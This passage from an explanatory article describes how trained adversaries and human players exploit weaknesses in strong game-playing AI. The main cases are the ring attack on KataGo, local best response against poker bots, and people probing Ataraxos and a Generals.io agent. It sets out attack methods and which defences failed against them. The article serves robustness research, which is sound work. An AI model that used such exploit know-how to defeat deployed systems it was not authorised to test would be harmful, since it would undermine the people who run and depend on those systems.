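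The adversary is a poor Go player, and ordinary amateurs beat it. Its strategy depends on an opponent who helps to build the ring and then ignores the threat to it, and when it looks ahead, it simulates KataGo's replies. A person who sees the threat can defend the ring. Wang and colleagues put the adversary on an online Go server for a month and confirmed that novices could beat it.

The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo can't rate the adversary sensibly, since a 97% win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo even though amateurs beat it. The adversary isn't a strong player, but its wins over one of the strongest still fit poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues, which predicts few cycles in games between very strong players.

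Playing KataGo against its own checkpoints would not have exposed the weakness. The adversary that beat the newest network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training. The weakness therefore probably existed for most of the run, and in that time no version of KataGo learned to exploit it or defend against it.

### Beating Go programs by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually anyone. Others have since used the attack against several leading Go programs.

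The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still predicted KataGo's moves when playing these programs. Pelrine, who had understood the general strategy, beat Leela Zero even when the program used 100,000 visits per move.

Many people, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. The attack is evidently much easier to carry out than to discover. But most of those players used KataGo to learn or to analyse their games, so their failure to find the attack doesn't show what a determined group could have found.

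Like KataGo, a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero lost to a trained attacker. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method, and their attacker won 90% of Go games when the copy did no search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks. It learned a slightly different ring attack and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, but only 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

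Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. They judged each defence by training new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Prepared positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
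| Prepared positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

**Prepared positions.** By the time of these tests, KataGo had received over twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network. It still lost to rings, and also to an unrelated trick that uses Go's ban on repeating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo gives away two stones and needs to take one back, but the ban prevents the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. This attack needed 6% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It became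 less effective when KataGo searched more, probably because the trick takes only a few moves.

Tseng and colleagues trained the 2022 KataGo network to withstand the original adversary. They then trained the adversary to beat the improved network, and repeated both steps for nine rounds. In each defensive round, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

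With at least 16 visits, each network in this series usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the last adversary, which the final network had not trained against, still won 42% of games against that network at 65,536 visits.

The adversaries trained against the fifth, sixth and eighth networks in the series did relatively badly, which made those networks look especially robust. But the last adversary could beat all three, so the researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. AlphaStar's exploiters may also have become less successful because they got stuck in training, rather than because the agents they played against had become more robust.

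The separately trained adversary had not trained against the intermediate networks. It reached its 81% win rate with less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target, but its win rate stalled at 4% when the target used 4,096 visits. Another new adversary also failed at high search. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the 2022 network at high search, so the nine rounds had made the network much harder to attack from a fresh start.

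KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points on the board. Wu and others suspected that such a network might judge groups too locally to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. A new adversary won 78% of games against it when it used twice as many visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

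*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs and loses to the original adversary much less often. The improvement may not hold against new adversaries, since KataGo's networks had also learned to beat the original adversary and then lost to newly trained ones.

One participant in the online discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasted two possibilities. KataGo might almost understand rings of stones and have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The experiments mostly support the second. Nearly all the reliable new attacks used rings, which differed in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the networks had to learn many of them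 separately.

In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them once they were known. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a faster way of producing varied attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

### KataGo since 2024

In his Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". The number of possible cases grows very quickly because the right answer can depend on the size of the ring, its eyes, the empty points next to each group and fights elsewhere on the board. Developers can add more examples, but they will probably still miss some combination.

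KataGo has continued to get stronger by its own ratings. The KataGo project announced a large new network on its training site in April 2026, and it rates its networks from about two million games. It warns that the ratings may be slightly inflated because all of these games are between KataGo networks. A network that learned to handle rings perfectly would gain almost no rating points, because its opponents hardly ever attack that way.

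The KataGo project has also released transformer networks, according to AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games. The ring attack still worked against a transformer trained in 2024, so the new design alone is no reason to expect that it has stopped working. KataGo's transformers may be more robust than that one if their training included many prepared ring positions. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to train an adversary against them, so how much effort a successful attack would now take is unknown.

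### Poker bots that could lose more than a player who always folds

Poker programs usually compute their strategies by playing a simplified version of the game against themselves many times. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling, 2016) introduced a quick way to test such strategies, called local best response. It requires knowing how the bot would act with every hand it could hold. The method uses the bot's earlier bets to work out which hands it probably has, then takes the action that would win the most on average if nobody bet again.

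That last assumption is crude, so a perfect opponent could win at least as much and probably more. Even so, the method exposed very large weaknesses in bots that had done well against other bots. All the bots tested, including the second- and third-place finishers in a major 2016 competition, could lose substantially more than a player who folds every hand.

In two-player poker, a player who always folds loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of two compulsory bets). Bots that treated similar hands as identical, to make the game small enough to solve, lost at least four times as much, over 3 big blinds per hand, to the opponent best able to exploit them. Bots that kept all the hands distinct could consider very few bet sizes, and an opponent could exploit that heavily too.

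The poker bots played badly in the full game largely because their developers had removed parts of it in advance, whereas KataGo trained on the full game but hardly ever encountered rings. The attacker also knew the poker bot's whole strategy, which no human player does. Still, head-to-head results were as poor a guide to the poker bots' worst-case performance as they had been to KataGo's.

### Systems tested mainly by people

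Several other strong systems have faced people looking for weaknesses, but their published evaluations don't centre on a program trained to attack them. One such system was a group of agents that played Capture the Flag in the first-person shooter *Quake III Arena*, using only the screen pixels and the score. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports a large tournament in which the agents won more often than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates. The project also gave professional game testers practice time to look for exploits. This was a harder test than the tournament, though it could reveal only what the testers thought to try in the time they had.

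Ataraxos, the Stratego program, faced an even more demanding human opponent, Niemeijer. Three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered the program heavily handicapped because Niemeijer could adapt to its play over 20 games and it could not adapt to his. Niemeijer won only one game. If his chance of winning was the same in every game, that result is consistent with a chance as high as about 22%, but a reliable exploit would almost certainly have produced more wins.

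In Barrage, Sokota and colleagues also tested the program without search against the players ranked third and fourth in the world. It won 36 games and lost 12 against one, and won 29 and lost 17 against the other. Including Niemeijer's two series, three leading players played 200 games of Barrage knowing that the program would not adapt, and none of them won a series.

An experiment with Ataraxos showed that search can weaken a program when it relies too heavily on the program's own network to predict opponents. Ataraxos chooses a move by playing out possible continuations with its own network on both sides, then shifting its usual choice towards the moves that did best. A penalty keeps the new choice close to the usual one. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without search. The search had started to exploit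 quirks of the network that other opponents did not share. The researchers could detect this because they measured the rating against a different, fixed opponent.

The *Generals.io* agent trained only against its current version, the method that led to the most forgetting in DeepMind's AlphaStar experiment. Straka and colleagues partly offset this by averaging the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training and using the average in play. They expected the average to retain skills against opponents that the newest version no longer met. From the 4,000th round on, the averaged version was rated an average of 65 Elo points above the newest one. Averaging therefore made the agent stronger, but games between two versions from one run can't show whether it also made the agent harder to exploit.

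Games against people provide better evidence. The agent won 70% of its rated games against the strongest human players on the ladder, those rated 100 or more. The player shimatetsu won 18 of 50 games, a larger share than Mithraaaa won. Neither record suggests that the player had a reliable exploit, unless they discovered it near the end.

### Does the game or the test explain the difference?

The tests differed in what the attacker knew about the program, how much effort went into the search, and how often the attacker could try again:

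| Program | Attacker | Access | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Trained adversary | Could query the network | 2,223 GPU-days, with as many games as needed | Won 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Poker bots, 2016 | Local best response | Full strategy | A simple calculation at each decision | Won over 3 big blinds per hand from some bots |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | The public | Games only | 78 hours, 3,193 teams | One team won ten in a row |
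| Ataraxos, 2025 | Niemeijer | Games only | 20 games over three weeks | Won 1, drew 4 |
| *Generals.io* agent, 2026 | Mithraaaa | Games only | 256 games | Won 26% |

The type of game could explain part of the pattern. In Go both players see the whole board, so an attacker can steer the program into a particular position and check whether the plan is working. In Stratego the pieces are hidden, and Ataraxos varies its layouts and moves at random, so any single plan is less reliable. However, the poker bots were vulnerable despite hidden cards and random play.

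Self-play can produce both fragile and robust programs for the same game. An earlier *Generals.io* project found that self-play with rewards only for wins and losses settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. Straka and colleagues used the same reward with far more training, and their program reached the top of the ladder.

The effort put into each test and the attacker's access to the system explain the results better. The two attackers that won most decisively were programs with inside information about their targets. KataGo is the most informative case, because it was widely used for about three years without anyone reporting the ring attack, then lost almost every game to an adversary trained to beat it. The good results of Ataraxos and the *Generals.io* agent against people therefore don't rule out a similar weakness.

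However, researchers would need to run similar attacks on more programs before concluding that such weaknesses exist in every game. These attacks may not require much computing power. Ataraxos trained for a week on 16 GPUs, and the *Generals.io* agent trained for a week on four. If an attack needed 14% of the target's training compute, as in Go, it would take about 16 GPU-days for Ataraxos and 4 for the *Generals.io* agent, though hidden information might make the attacker learn more slowly. Both teams have released their code. An attack on Ataraxos would probably have to start against the network without search, as the attack on KataGo did, because Ataraxos takes about 300 times as long to choose each move when it uses search.
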